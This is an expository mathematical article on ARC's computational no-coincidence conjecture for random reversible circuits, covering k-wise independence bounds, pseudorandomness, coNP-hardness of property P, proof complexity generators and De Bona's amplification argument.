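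ARC hopes that π will be written in a formal language that can express every kind of structure that leads to P, just as formal proof languages can express every kind of proof. V would interpret this language and check whether the circuit has the structure described. "This wire is flipped" and "these wires are untouched" would be two very simple statements in it.

The two conditions don't require any of this, so the conjecture is weaker than what ARC actually believes.

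### Why the choice of gates matters

Aaronson loosely describes ARC's random reversible circuits as "circuits of Toffoli gates". If they contained only Toffoli gates, the conjecture would be trivial. A Toffoli gate flips its third bit only when the first two are both 1, so if every wire starts at 0, no gate changes anything and the output is all zeros. That input and output both end in n zeros, so no such circuit has P.

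There would then be no circuits for V to accept, so the first condition would require nothing. A program that rejected everything would satisfy both conditions, and the conjecture would be true but imply nothing about explanations.

ARC's gates avoid this because only one in eight of the 40,320 bijections leaves 000 unchanged. A single layer of n gates therefore keeps an all-zero input at zero with probability 8⁻ⁿ.

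A much smaller set of gates would also work. Gay, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*, prove that random reversible circuits resemble random permutations in certain respects, and their main result holds even if every gate has the form

(x, b) → (x, b XOR f(x)).

Here x stands for two of the bits, b is the third, and f is any rule that turns x into a single bit. If f is AND, the gate is the Toffoli gate. If f is always 1, the gate flips b. There are 16 possible rules, and half of them give 1 when both bits of x are 0, so the all-zeros input is no longer special.

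Gates on only two wires would be too weak. Gay and colleagues point out that any circuit made of such gates is affine, meaning that each output bit is the XOR of some of the input bits, possibly flipped. Deciding whether the circuit has P means setting the last n input bits to zero and checking whether the other 2n bits can make the last n output bits zero. A computer can quickly tell whether the resulting n linear equations in 2n unknowns have a solution, so V would need no advice.

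The chance estimate would also be wrong for two-wire gates. A random system of this kind has no solution with probability about 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. For n = 20, that is about one in two million, whereas the estimate is 10^−455,391. A random affine circuit would rarely have P, but it would not be an outrageous coincidence if one did.

### How long can the advice be?

The conjecture allows the length of π to be polynomial in the circuit's size. The Alignment Research Center suspects that a length proportional to the circuit's size, up to logarithmic factors, would be enough. This would leave room for a short comment on each gate.

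The difference is large for circuits of moderate size. For n = 16, the circuit takes about 93,000 bits to write down. The cube of this number is about 8 × 10¹⁴, while only about 4 billion (2³²) inputs end in 16 zeros. Advice of cubic length could therefore list the output for each of them, which would prove P without explaining anything, but advice of nearly linear length would be too short for the list. For n = 100, even advice of cubic length would be far too short, since the circuit takes about 28 million bits and there are about 10⁶⁰ such inputs.

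### What would the answer show?

The Toffoli version shows how such a conjecture can be true for an unsatisfying reason. ARC thinks its own conjecture is more likely to have this problem than to be false. If it does turn out to be false, ARC says it may lose confidence that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

If the conjecture is true, Dunbar and Aaronson would take this as evidence that rare behaviors leave detectable structure in a circuit, which would make it feasible to interpret AI models. If it is false, they would take this as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and would expect to find them inside AI models.

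The second inference seems too strong. V has to accept every circuit with P, so one exceptional circuit at each of infinitely many sizes would be enough to make it fail, even if nearly all other circuits with P had obvious explanations. A disproof might then have very little bearing on the circuits people are likely to encounter.

Nobody has settled the question. Aaronson is skeptical, and thinks that when a network has the corresponding property, it might by default be for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". It would be surprising if this were true of typical reversible circuits with the property, because the inscrutable circuits would have to outnumber those with a flipped wire. It is more plausible that some inscrutable circuits exist, which would be enough to make the conjecture false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* also leans towards the conjecture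 being false, while Dunbar and Aaronson's joint paper takes no position on the neural-network version.

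## Do random reversible circuits behave like random permutations?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) estimates that property P has probability e^(−2ⁿ) by treating a random reversible circuit as a uniformly random permutation. The distribution can't be exactly uniform, because there are far fewer circuits than permutations. For n = 16, the number of circuits in ARC's model has about 27,908 digits, while the number of permutations of the 2⁴⁸ possible strings has about 4 × 10¹⁵ digits.

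Short random circuits can still resemble random permutations in two weaker ways. Mathematicians have proved that a circuit's outputs for any few inputs look almost random, which is enough to show that P is very rare. They have also conjectured, but not proved, that no efficient program can tell the circuit from a random permutation.

### Almost k-wise independence

Let w be the number of wires (3n in ARC's circuits). A random circuit is almost k-wise independent with error ε if, for any k distinct inputs fixed in advance, the probability of any event involving their k outputs is within ε of its probability under a uniformly random permutation.

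The case k = 1 is easy. One of ARC's random gates sends a given 3-bit string to each of the eight possible strings equally often, so each output is exactly uniform after a single layer of ARC's circuit. The case k = 2 needs more layers, because if two inputs differ on only one wire, all but one of the gates in the first layer receive the same bits from both, and the outputs of that layer still agree on at least w − 3 wires.

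The amount of randomness in the circuit limits how large k can be. Choosing one of ARC's circuits for n = 16 takes about 93,000 random bits, and k random 48-bit outputs contain about 48 × k bits. Once k is above about 1,900, the circuits can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of outputs.

Interest in this property began with block ciphers such as DES and AES, which encrypt data by repeating simple invertible steps. Hoory's *Simple permutations mix well* calls the mathematical justification for such designs "troubling". Almost k-wise independence provides some of the missing justification. For example, Gay and colleagues note that k = 2 is enough to protect a cipher against linear and differential cryptanalysis, two standard kinds of attack.

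### The random walk on k-tuples

Nearly all the proofs work by tracking k inputs through the circuit together. Each random gate maps the current k-tuple of strings to another, so the circuit produces a random walk on k-tuples. If the distribution of the final tuple barely depends on the starting tuple, the circuit is almost k-wise independent.

Suppose the gates act one at a time, each on three randomly chosen wires. Let M be the matrix of probabilities that the walk moves from each tuple to each other tuple in one step. A gate and its inverse are equally likely, so M is symmetric. Applying M doesn't change the uniform distribution, so the uniform distribution is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The spectral gap is 1 − λ, where λ is the next largest eigenvalue.

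The proof that a large gap gives fast mixing has three steps:

1. Split the walk's starting distribution into the uniform distribution and a remainder. The remainder has length less than 1, where length means the square root of the sum of squares.
2. Each gate leaves the uniform part alone and multiplies the length of the remainder by at most λ. After T gates, its length is at most λᵀ.
3. Convert this length into a difference in probabilities. There are fewer than 2^(wk) tuples, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the error is at most ½ × 2^(wk/2) × λᵀ.

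The error is therefore below ε once

T ≥ (0.35wk + ln(1/ε)) / (1 − λ).

For k = 1, the gap is exactly 3/w, or 1/16 for a circuit with 48 wires. Each gate replaces the bits on three random wires with fresh random bits. Information about the value of a single wire disappears most slowly, surviving each gate with probability 1 − 3/w.

For k = 2, it is enough to track the wires on which the two strings differ. If the strings agree on all three wires that a gate acts on, they still agree there afterwards. If they differ on at least one of the three, the new pattern of differences is equally likely to be any of the seven patterns with at least one difference. Those seven patterns contain 12 differences in total, an average of 12/7 each. Two strings that differ on one wire will therefore differ on more and more wires until they differ on about half. But the process starts slowly, because the chance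 that a given gate changes the number of differences from one is only 3/w × 4/7, or 12/(7w).

For larger k, the difficult tuples are those whose strings agree on most wires, because most gates then change the strings in the same way. Even for k = 2 and w = 48, the table has about 2⁹⁶ rows, so nobody can compute λ directly, and the proofs have to bound it in other ways.

### From Gowers to the current bounds

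Gowers began this work in 1996 in *An almost m-wise independent random permutation of the cube*, where m is the k used here. He applied random bijections to random sets of three wires and proved that the gap is at least 1 divided by a polynomial in w and k. To prove this, he chose a route of permitted moves between every two tuples. If no single move appears in too many routes, the walk has no bottleneck, so the gap can't be too small.

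Later papers quote different sizes for the resulting circuit. *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing*, by Canetti, Chamon and colleagues, gives a size of order w³k³ log(1/ε). *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes*, by Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba (2026), gives about w³k(w² + k)(w³ + k), which grows like w⁸ when k is fixed. Both are polynomial, but the second would require far more than the n³ gates in ARC's circuits.

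Hoory, Avner Magen, Steven Myers and Charles Rackoff improved the gap to about 1/(w²k²) in 2004. They used the gates described earlier that XOR one bit with a function of two others, called width-2 gates. Brodsky and Hoory, in *Simple Permutations Mix Even Better*, then raised it to about 1/(w²k) by dividing the traffic between two tuples among many routes.

He and O'Donnell (2024), in *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits*, used a different idea from research on quantum circuits. Suppose a random permutation acts on a large set S of the wires, and the k strings all differ from each other on S. Their new values on S are k random draws without replacement, which is almost the same as k independent draws. With 20 wires in S and k = 10, for example, independent draws would produce a repeat only about 0.004% of the time. If we then apply a random permutation to a second set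 of wires that overlaps S and covers the rest, the whole tuple becomes nearly random. The approximation fails for tuples in which two of the strings agree on S, so He and O'Donnell show separately that the walk soon leaves those tuples.

This allowed them to reduce a circuit on many wires to circuits on fewer wires, and they obtained a gap of order 1/(wk log k). They also proved a bound for brickwork circuits, in which each gate acts on three neighboring wires in a line and the gate positions are fixed except for a random shift of each layer. These circuits need a depth roughly proportional to w, which is the best possible dependence on w because in a much shallower circuit the first wire couldn't affect the last. Gay and colleagues avoided this limit by arranging the wires in a square grid and randomizing all the rows, then all the columns, and so on, so that the depth grows only like √w.

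In these results the gap shrinks as k grows, but Chen, Haah and colleagues (2024) proved in *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* that it doesn't have to. Martin Kassabov had found a small set of permutations whose random walk has a gap that doesn't depend on k or on the number of strings. Chen and colleagues built each of these permutations from about w small gates, then showed that replacing this walk with random gates reduces the gap by no more than a factor of order w³. They then used an argument about overlapping sets of wires to improve the gap to about 1/w, apart from logarithmic factors, provided k is less than about 2^(w/6.1). Their gates are chosen from all 40,320 bijections, as in ARC's model.

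*More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (Gretta, He and Pelecanos, 2024) uses log-Sobolev inequalities instead of the spectral gap. These inequalities bound how quickly a distribution's entropy approaches its maximum, and using them largely avoids the overhead of step 3 above. The resulting bound is better when ε is fairly large and worse when ε is tiny.

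The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors other than log(1/ε).

| Work | Gates | Sufficient size or depth |
|---|---|---|
| Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff | Width-2, random wires | w²k²(wk + log(1/ε)) gates |
| Brodsky and Hoory | Width-2, random wires | w²k(wk + log(1/ε)) gates |
| He and O'Donnell | Width-2, random wires | wk(wk + log(1/ε)) gates |
| He and O'Donnell | Width-2, brickwork | Depth k(wk + log(1/ε)) |
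| Gretta and colleagues | Width-2, random wires | wk log(1/ε) gates |
| Chen and colleagues | All bijections, random wires | w(wk + log(1/ε)) gates |
| Gay and colleagues | Width-2, square grid | Depth √w × k³, for error 2^(−k√w) |

Much shallower circuits are enough if a constant error is acceptable, but Property P requires a far smaller error. *Optimal Scaling of Unitary Design Formation in U(1)-Symmetric Random Circuits* (2026) uses almost k-wise independent permutations whose circuit depth grows only like k(log w)³, up to smaller factors, when gates can join any wires.

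Chen and colleagues also deduced that long random circuits are incompressible. With high probability, a random circuit of L gates, where L is at most about 2ʷ, has no equivalent with fewer than about L/(w³ log w) gates. Long random reversible circuits therefore don't collapse the way deep circuits of AND and OR gates do. For ARC's n³ gates, however, the bound is less than one gate, so it provides no information.

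### The conjecture about efficient tests

Almost k-wise independence limits what anyone can learn from k outputs, even with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers usually want a pseudorandom permutation instead. A random circuit is one if no polynomial-time program can distinguish it from a uniformly random permutation with more than a negligible advantage, even when the program can request outputs for inputs of its choice. The program may make any polynomial number of requests, so no fixed k covers every such program.

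According to Canetti and colleagues, Gowers's 1996 paper implicitly conjectured that random reversible circuits of some polynomial size are pseudorandom. When ARC models circuits as random permutations, it relies on a stronger version, in which a depth of about w is enough. A proof of either version would show that P ≠ NP. If P equaled NP, a program could collect enough outputs and efficiently search for a small circuit that fits them. It would find one if the outputs came from a small circuit, but almost never if they came from a random permutation.

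Some evidence for the conjecture comes from theorems about independence. In 2004, Hoory and his coauthors conjectured that a permutation composed of simple random steps is pseudorandom if it is 4-wise independent with exponentially small error. They chose four because algebraic examples show that 3-wise independence isn't enough, and nobody knew of an efficient test that could distinguish a 4-wise independent permutation built from simple steps from a random one.

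Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro (2025), in *When Simple Permutations Mix Poorly*, disproved this. They constructed steps in which each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits. The composition of these steps is 4-wise independent but easy to distinguish from a random permutation. The same is possible with k-wise independence for any constant k.

In a quantum version of the result from Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba, nearly every step applies a gate from the Clifford group, a limited class of quantum gates that leave recognizable patterns. About one step in n², where n is the number of quantum bits, applies a different kind of gate. These exceptions are common enough to satisfy the quantum counterpart of k-wise independence but too rare to erase the patterns, so the process can still be told apart from a random one. This isn't a reason to doubt Gowers's conjecture, because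 every bijection is equally likely in ARC's circuits, so they don't depend on rare gates in this way. But the result does make k-wise independence for a fixed k weaker evidence than it seemed in 2004. Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba suggest studying circuits made of small gates, with k growing in proportion to n.

Canetti and colleagues cite quantum-mechanical arguments by Claudio Chamon and others that slightly more than w random gates in total may be enough. William He and Ryan O'Donnell prove that some reversible circuits of polynomial size are pseudorandom if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. But those circuits are deliberately designed, so the result doesn't show that typical random circuits are pseudorandom. Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba describe the conjecture as still wide open.

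Even if the conjecture is true, it applies to programs that can check only a circuit's outputs, whereas ARC's verifier reads the circuit itself. At least in its usual polynomial-time form, the conjecture also wouldn't immediately show that P is rare. To have a reasonable chance of detecting P, a program would need to try about 2ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros and find that none of their outputs end that way, which takes more than polynomial time.

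### An upper bound on how often P holds

Pairwise independence gives a bound without the cryptographic conjecture. Let N be the number of inputs ending in n zeros whose outputs also end in n zeros, so P holds exactly when N = 0. As in the earlier estimate, the mean of N is 2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ.

If the outputs are pairwise independent, the variance of N is the sum of the individual variances:

2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ × (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) < 2ⁿ.

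For a truly random permutation it is slightly smaller still, because two inputs can't share an output. If N = 0, then N is 2ⁿ away from its mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most the variance divided by the square of the distance, so

P(N = 0) ≤ 2ⁿ / 2²ⁿ = 2⁻ⁿ.

This is already below the 1% in ARC's conjecture when n = 7.

The circuits are only almost pairwise independent, with some error ε. There are about 2⁴ⁿ ordered pairs of inputs, and each can add up to ε to the variance. To keep the total added variance below 2ⁿ, we need ε to be at most 2⁻³ⁿ, which is 2⁻ʷ. The bound on P then at most roughly doubles. For n = 16, the error must be less than one in 10¹⁴, so results with constant error don't help here.

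With k = 2 and ε = 2⁻³ⁿ, He and O'Donnell's theorem requires on the order of n² gates. The theorem is for width-2 gates, but using all bijections of three bits instead can't reduce the gap, because averaging over them randomizes the bits at least as thoroughly. ARC's circuits have n³ gates, so if we place that many gates one at a time on random wires, P has probability at most about 2 × 2⁻ⁿ for all sufficiently large n. We can't tell from the theorem how large n must be, because its constant isn't explicit.

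ARC's model differs slightly, since every wire enters exactly one gate in each layer, but we can still follow the differences between two strings. If the strings differ in one position, they still differ in exactly one after a layer with probability 3/7. If they differ in several, the differences usually enter different gates and multiply. The slowest pairs to mix should therefore be those that keep a single difference, which happens for all n² layers with probability (3/7)^(n²), or about 10⁻⁹⁴ for n = 16. On this rough calculation, about 2.5n layers would reduce the error to 2⁻³ⁿ, so n² layers are more than enough, and at most about one circuit in 65,000 has P when n = 16.

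### What larger k adds

Chebyshev's inequality uses only the mean and variance of N. If the circuit is k-wise independent for some larger even k, we can use the first k moments, meaning the averages of N, N², and so on up to Nᵏ. Choose any polynomial q of degree k/2 with q(0) = 1. Since q(N)² is never negative and equals 1 when N = 0, its average is at least P(N = 0). This average depends only on the first k moments, which for fixed k and large n are almost those of a Poisson distribution with mean μ = 2ⁿ. The best choice of q then gives approximately

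P(N = 0) ≤ 1 / (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μ^(k/2)/(k/2)!).

For n = 16, the bound is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ with k = 2, 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ with k = 4, and 10⁻¹⁷⁶ with k = 100. These figures assume that the error ε is negligible, which requires a smaller ε as k grows.

The denominator is the beginning of the series for e^μ, so the bound approaches e^(−2ⁿ) as k increases. But for any fixed k, the last term dominates when n is large, and the bound is only of order 2^(−nk/2). For the denominator to include most of the series' sum, k/2 must be about as large as 2ⁿ. For n = 16, that means k of about 130,000, but ARC's circuits contain too little randomness for k to be much above 1,900.

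We can still let k grow with n. With n³ gates on random wires, Chen and colleagues' theorem allows k to be about n/log³n with a small enough error, so the probability of P is at most 2^(−cn²/log³n) for some positive constant c. The lower bound from a single flipped wire is roughly e^(−n²), because a given wire enters about n² of the gates. The two exponents match apart from logarithms and constants, so for large n, P isn't much more common than the simplest reason for it.

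This supports Jacob Hilton's expectation that only a tiny fraction of random circuits have P. In the model with gates on random wires, that expectation is a theorem for large n. The theorem removes any practical difference between the two wordings of ARC's second condition, but it doesn't show that the verifier exists.

Improving these methods could not bring the bound down to e^(−2ⁿ) for short circuits, because the flipped wire makes the true probability larger than that. In ARC's layered model, a circuit with D layers has P with probability at least ½ × 35^(−D). This lower bound falls to e^(−2ⁿ) only when D is about 0.28 × 2ⁿ. For n = 16, that is about 18,000 layers, compared with ARC's 256, and for n = 100 it is about 4 × 10²⁹, compared with 10,000.

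## How the conjecture relates to NP and coNP

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes its conjecture as a much weaker version of NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false, and ARC agrees. Whether this counts against the conjecture depends on how much easier the task becomes when the verifier V is allowed some mistakes.

### Deciding P is coNP-hard

Property P is in coNP because a single input that ends in n zeros, and whose output also ends in n zeros, is enough to show that a circuit lacks P. ARC shows that P is also one of the hardest problems in coNP. Its proof turns any ordinary circuit into a reversible circuit that has P exactly when the ordinary circuit outputs 0 on every input (is unsatisfiable).

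Let C be an ordinary circuit with n input bits and one output bit. The reversible circuit C′ has 3n wires in three groups, x, y and z, with n wires each. It computes C(x) and then does one of two things:

- If C(x) = 1, it leaves all the wires as they were.
- If C(x) = 0, it flips every bit of z.

C′ never changes x, so applying it twice restores the original input, which makes C′ reversible. P concerns only inputs where z is all zeros. If C(x) = 1 for some x, C′ leaves z as all zeros for that x, and P fails. If C(x) = 0 for every x, C′ always turns z into n ones, and P holds. So C′ has P exactly when C is unsatisfiable.

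For example, suppose n = 1 and C outputs its input bit. Then C is satisfiable because C(1) = 1, and C′ lacks P because it sends 100 to 100. If C always outputs 0 instead, C′ always flips the last wire and therefore has P.

A footnote in ARC's post states the opposite, that C′ has P if and only if C is satisfiable. This must be a slip, because it contradicts the definition of P and would make deciding P, a problem in coNP, NP-hard, which would prove NP = coNP. ARC's conclusion that deciding P is coNP-hard is still correct.

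The proof also requires a quick way to build C′ from gates on three wires, even if C has far more than n gates. One way is to add unused inputs to C until n is larger than the number of gates, so that the z wires provide enough workspace. The reversible circuit stores the result of each of C's gates on a separate z wire, flips a spare z wire if the final result is 0, and then runs the storing steps backwards to clear the workspace. This takes about twice as many gates as C has. This circuit may differ from C′ when z doesn't start at zero, but those inputs don't affect P.

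This construction relies on wires that start at 0. In a related problem, *strong equivalence*, no wire has a guaranteed starting value, and the task is to decide whether two reversible circuits agree on every input. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (2013) shows that this problem is also coNP-complete.

### Why 99% and not 100%?

Suppose V were never allowed to accept a circuit that lacks P. Any π that V accepted would then be a certificate of P. Since every problem in coNP can be turned into a question about P, every problem in coNP would have short certificates, and NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, then P has short certificates, and V can simply check them. (The 100% has to refer to circuits that lack P, because V must accept all the others.)

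One reader asked why ARC believes the 99% version but rejects the 100% version. Hilton answered that 99% of random objects look random, but not 100% of them. In a random string of ten million bits, for example, the chance that the share of 0s falls outside the range from 49.9% to 50.1% is less than one in a billion. But a string of ten million 0s is still possible, and a program that must be right about every string must be right about that one too.

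In the 99% version, V only has to detect some structure that makes the circuit look non-random in a way that could lead to P. Hilton suggests that V could begin by counting the gates of each type. If the proportions were very unusual, V could accept the circuit without examining it further. In the 100% version, V would still have to determine whether each of these unusual circuits has P.

In the circuits from ARC's hardness proof, no gate ever changes the 2n wires in x and y. At most one in 34^(2n³) random circuits has this feature, which for n = 4 is less than one in 10¹⁹⁵. V can therefore accept every such circuit without determining whether any of the original circuits is satisfiable, and its error rate stays far below 1%. So P being coNP-hard is not evidence against the conjecture. A hard question would be a problem for V only if someone could build it into a circuit that otherwise looks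 random.

Neyman says ARC chose 99% mainly for convenience. He suspects V could reject all but an exponentially small share of random circuits. He also suspects that 99% could be replaced by 1 − ε for any small ε, as long as V's running time or the length of π is allowed to grow as ε shrinks, perhaps exponentially in 1/ε. With a smaller ε, V can accept fewer circuits merely for looking unusual, so it has to check more carefully whether their structure could lead to P.

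If ε is small enough, V can't make any mistakes. ARC's model has about 10^27,907 circuits for n = 16, so an error rate below 10^−27,907 among the circuits that lack P would mean no errors. A polynomial-time verifier that made no errors at any size would again imply NP = coNP.

### A coNP subset of an NP-complete set

The conjecture can also be stated without mentioning explanations, as the claim that the NP-complete set of circuits that lack P has a coNP subset containing 99% of random circuits. This subset consists of the circuits that V rejects for every advice string π. It is in coNP because one accepted π shows that a circuit isn't in it. All its circuits lack P, because V has to accept some π for every circuit with P. If NP = coNP, the whole NP-complete set would be in coNP.

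Small subsets of this kind are easy to find. For example, a program can quickly recognize circuits in which every gate leaves 000 unchanged. They all lack P for the same reason as circuits of Toffoli gates, but they make up only a fraction 8^(−n³) of random circuits. It is harder to cover nearly all the rest while leaving out every circuit that has P.

### Certifying that a string is not an output

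Complexity theorists study several similar questions about generators. A generator is an efficiently computable function G that turns n bits into a longer string of N bits. Its range is the set of strings it can output. If N = 10n, the range contains at most one in 2⁹ⁿ N-bit strings, so a random string is almost certainly outside it. An input that produces a string certifies that the string is in the range, but there may be no short certificate that a string is outside it.

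Steven Rudich introduced demi-bits generators in 1997. G is a demi-bits generator if no efficient program with advice can accept a large share of all strings without accepting any in G's range. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (Ren, Wang and Zhong, 2025) discusses several candidates.

The strings outside a demi-bits generator's range form a coNP set, and a program that broke the generator would provide an NP subset of it. ARC's conjecture is instead about the existence of a large coNP subset of an NP set, so the security of a demi-bits generator doesn't directly support or contradict it.

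The two claims are also intuitively compatible. To certify that a typical string is outside the range is to certify that it lacks a particular kind of structure, which is sometimes infeasible if demi-bits generators exist. ARC instead hopes to certify the structure that is present in the rare circuits that have P.

One important generator takes a description of a small circuit and outputs the circuit's truth table, which lists its output for every input. A string outside the generator's range is the truth table of a function that no circuit of that size can compute. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost all functions of n bits need circuits of size about 2ⁿ/n. But as Li, Ren and Zhong (2026) note in *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator*, the best lower bound anyone has proved on the size of unrestricted circuits for an explicit function is only slightly above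 3n.

For truth tables, the analogue of ARC's conjecture is easy to prove. Extremely few functions have a small circuit, and that circuit can serve as π. V compares the circuit's outputs with the truth table and accepts if they all match, so it accepts every function with a small circuit and rejects almost all random functions. P is harder to handle because it requires that something never happens, and no comparable certificate is known for that.

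### Proofs that are hard for every string

A proof complexity generator must meet a stricter requirement than a demi-bits generator. In a given formal proof system, no string can have a short proof that it is outside the generator's range. A demi-bits generator only requires that a noticeable share of strings have no such proof.

Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow observed that NP and coNP differ exactly when no proof system has short proofs of all tautologies, which are formulas that are true for all values of their variables. *On the existence of strong proof complexity generators* (Krajíček, 2022) examines the stronger conjecture that a single generator is hard for every proof system. The conjecture is equivalent to the claim that some efficient function makes each input one bit longer and has a range containing at least one member of every infinite NP set.

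To see why the two forms match, suppose that some infinite NP set lies entirely outside the range. A certificate that y belongs to this set also shows that y is outside the range. A proof system could accept these certificates as proofs, and the generator wouldn't be hard for that system. The conjecture also implies NP ≠ coNP. At least half of the strings of each length are outside the range, so the strings outside it form an infinite coNP set. If NP equaled coNP, this would also be an infinite NP set, and the range would have to contain one of its members, which is impossible.

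Krajíček's conjecture rules out short proofs that a string is outside the range, and it fails if even a few strings at infinitely many lengths have such proofs. ARC's conjecture requires a verifier that accepts some advice for every circuit with P, and a proposed verifier fails if it misses even one such circuit at infinitely many sizes. Both conjectures could be true, because they concern different objects and because ARC's advice doesn't have to be a proof.

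Ren and colleagues show that a demi-bits generator with enough extra output bits would imply a weaker version of Krajíček's conjecture, in which each proof system may have its own hard generator. Li and colleagues found a simpler connection. Keeping only a random subset of a demi-bits generator's output bits yields, with constant probability, a proof complexity generator.

Their argument uses a fact about sets of strings called Pajor's lemma:

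1. Call y hard if there is no short proof that y is outside the range of G. Suppose that a third of all N-bit strings are hard.
2. By Pajor's lemma, any M strings of N bits show every possible pattern on at least M different sets of positions. The hard strings therefore show every pattern on at least a third of all sets of positions.
3. Choose one of these sets and keep only those output bits of G. Any pattern z on the remaining positions is part of some hard string y.
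4. A short proof that the shortened generator never outputs z would also show that G never outputs y. But y is hard, so no such proof exists.

A random set contains about half of the N positions, so if N is more than 10n, the shortened generator still outputs more bits than it takes in.

The result turns a statement about many strings into one about every string, but only by changing the generator. This doesn't carry over directly to ARC's conjecture, which fixes the circuits and the property.

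### Short witnesses for random formulas

Each clause in a random 3SAT formula joins three literals (variables or their negations) with OR. A formula with n variables and more than about 4.3n random clauses is almost certainly unsatisfiable. In 2006, Uriel Feige, Jeong Han Kim and Eran Ofek proved that once the number of clauses reaches the order of n^1.4, almost every random formula has a short witness that it is unsatisfiable, as *Sparser Random 3SAT Refutation Algorithms and the Interpolation Problem* (2013) explains.

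The witness combines two quick calculations with a list. The first checks that each variable appears with a NOT about half the time, so any setting of the variables makes about half of all literals true, an average of 1.5 per clause. The second uses the eigenvalues of a matrix to show that, under any setting, at most about 3/4 of the clauses contain both true and false literals.

Now suppose that some setting satisfies the formula. Every clause then has at least one true literal, so at least about 1/4 of the clauses must have three. Since the average number of true literals per clause is 1.5, nearly all the other clauses must have exactly one (1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.5). Nearly every clause therefore has an odd number of true literals.

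The list shows that this is impossible by giving small groups of clauses that can't all have an odd number of true literals. For example, a group might be four clauses with the variables a, b, c; a, d, e; b, d, f; and c, e, f. Each variable appears twice, so if the four clauses contain an odd number of NOTs in total, every setting makes an odd number of their literals true. But four odd numbers add up to an even number, so at least one clause must have an even number of true literals. If the list contains enough groups and no clause is in too many of them, more clauses must have an even number of true literals than a satisfying setting would allow.

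Finding the list may be much harder than checking it. Efficient algorithms can certify that random formulas are unsatisfiable once they have on the order of n^1.5 clauses, according to *Witness of unsatisfiability for a random 3-satisfiability formula* (2013). The same paper argues, using non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, that the witnesses exist whenever there are more than 19n clauses. Ignoring unknown constants, a random formula with a million variables would have a witness once it had 19 million clauses by the physics argument, or about 250 million by the theorem, but the efficient algorithms would need about a billion. Feige conjectured that no efficient algorithm succeeds with high probability on formulas with few clauses, as Monroe (2025) discusses in *A Proposed Characterization of p-Simulation Between Theories*.

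ARC's conjecture also requires only that a suitable π exists, and finding it may be infeasible. But it allows the opposite kind of error from Feige, Kim and Ofek's method, which may miss a few unsatisfiable formulas but never accepts a satisfiable one. V must not miss any circuit that has P, though it may accept some that lack P.

| Program with advice | What it must accept | What it must always reject |
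|---|---|---|
| ARC's verifier | Every circuit with P | 99% of random circuits |
| Perfect verifier for P (NP = coNP) | Every circuit with P | Every circuit without P |
| Program that breaks a demi-bits generator | A large share of all strings | Every string in the range |
| Program that breaks Krajíček's generator | Infinitely many strings | Every string in the range |
| Checker for random 3SAT | Almost all random formulas with enough clauses | Every satisfiable formula |

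### Can the 99% be amplified?

In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (March 2025), De Bona asks whether a verifier with a 1% error rate can be turned into one with a much lower rate. The paper uses the weaker wording of the conjecture, which counts errors only among random circuits that lack P.

Let V₀ be a verifier that satisfies this version, and let M be the set of circuits that lack P but that V₀ accepts with some advice π. M is in NP, since an input that disproves P and a π that V₀ accepts together certify that a circuit is in M. The set of circuits that lack P is NP-complete, so there is an efficient function f that turns any circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when C is in M.

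The new verifier V₁ takes two pieces of advice and accepts C only if V₀ accepts both C and f(C). There are two cases to check:

- If C has P, it isn't in M, so f(C) also has P. V₀ accepts both circuits with suitable advice, and so V₁ accepts C.
- If C is one of V₀'s mistakes, f(C) lacks P. If V₀ rejects f(C) whatever the advice, V₁ rejects C and has corrected the mistake.

V₁ is therefore at least as accurate as V₀, but it is no better if V₀ also wrongly accepts f(C) whenever it wrongly accepts C. De Bona rules this out with an assumption called Reduction-Regularity. Under this assumption, there is a fixed δ > 0 such that, for any set of wrongly accepted circuits that makes up at most 1% of the circuits lacking P, some choice of f sends at least a fraction δ of the set to circuits outside it. Each step then multiplies the error rate by at most 1 − δ.

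If δ = 0.1, reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.01% takes 44 steps, because 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 1/100. Each step needs a new f, since the set of mistakes has changed.

The running time grows quickly. V₁ runs V₀ twice, V₂ runs V₁ twice, and so on, so 44 steps require 2⁴⁴ runs of V₀, or about 18 trillion. The circuits can also get longer at each step. If f turns a circuit of size s into one of size s^1.1, the exponent in the running time is multiplied by 1.1⁴⁴, or about 66, so a verifier that ran in time s² could then take about s¹³³. The running time is still polynomial for a fixed error rate, but De Bona's bound grows exponentially as the permitted error rate shrinks.

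### Is Reduction-Regularity plausible?

De Bona considers the assumption reasonable, but notes that V₀'s mistakes all have some structure that f might preserve. Translating the question about C into a satisfiability problem, and then into a reversible circuit, might avoid this by removing the original structure.

ARC's hardness proof suggests this may not work. If the second translation uses ARC's construction, every f(C) leaves 2n wires unchanged. ARC expects V₀ to accept circuits with that much structure, so V₀ would accept f(C) and V₁ would correct nothing. Reduction-Regularity requires only that some f works, but such an f would have to produce circuits that look ordinary enough for V₀ to reject.

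The assumption is also similar to the conjecture itself. Any circuit C for which V₀ rejects f(C) whatever the advice must be in M, so these circuits form a coNP subset of M. Reduction-Regularity is the assumption that this subset contains at least a fraction δ of M. The conjecture is the same kind of claim about all circuits that lack P, whereas M contains only the ones that V₀ has already failed to recognize. Hilton says he doesn't currently see why the assumption should be true.

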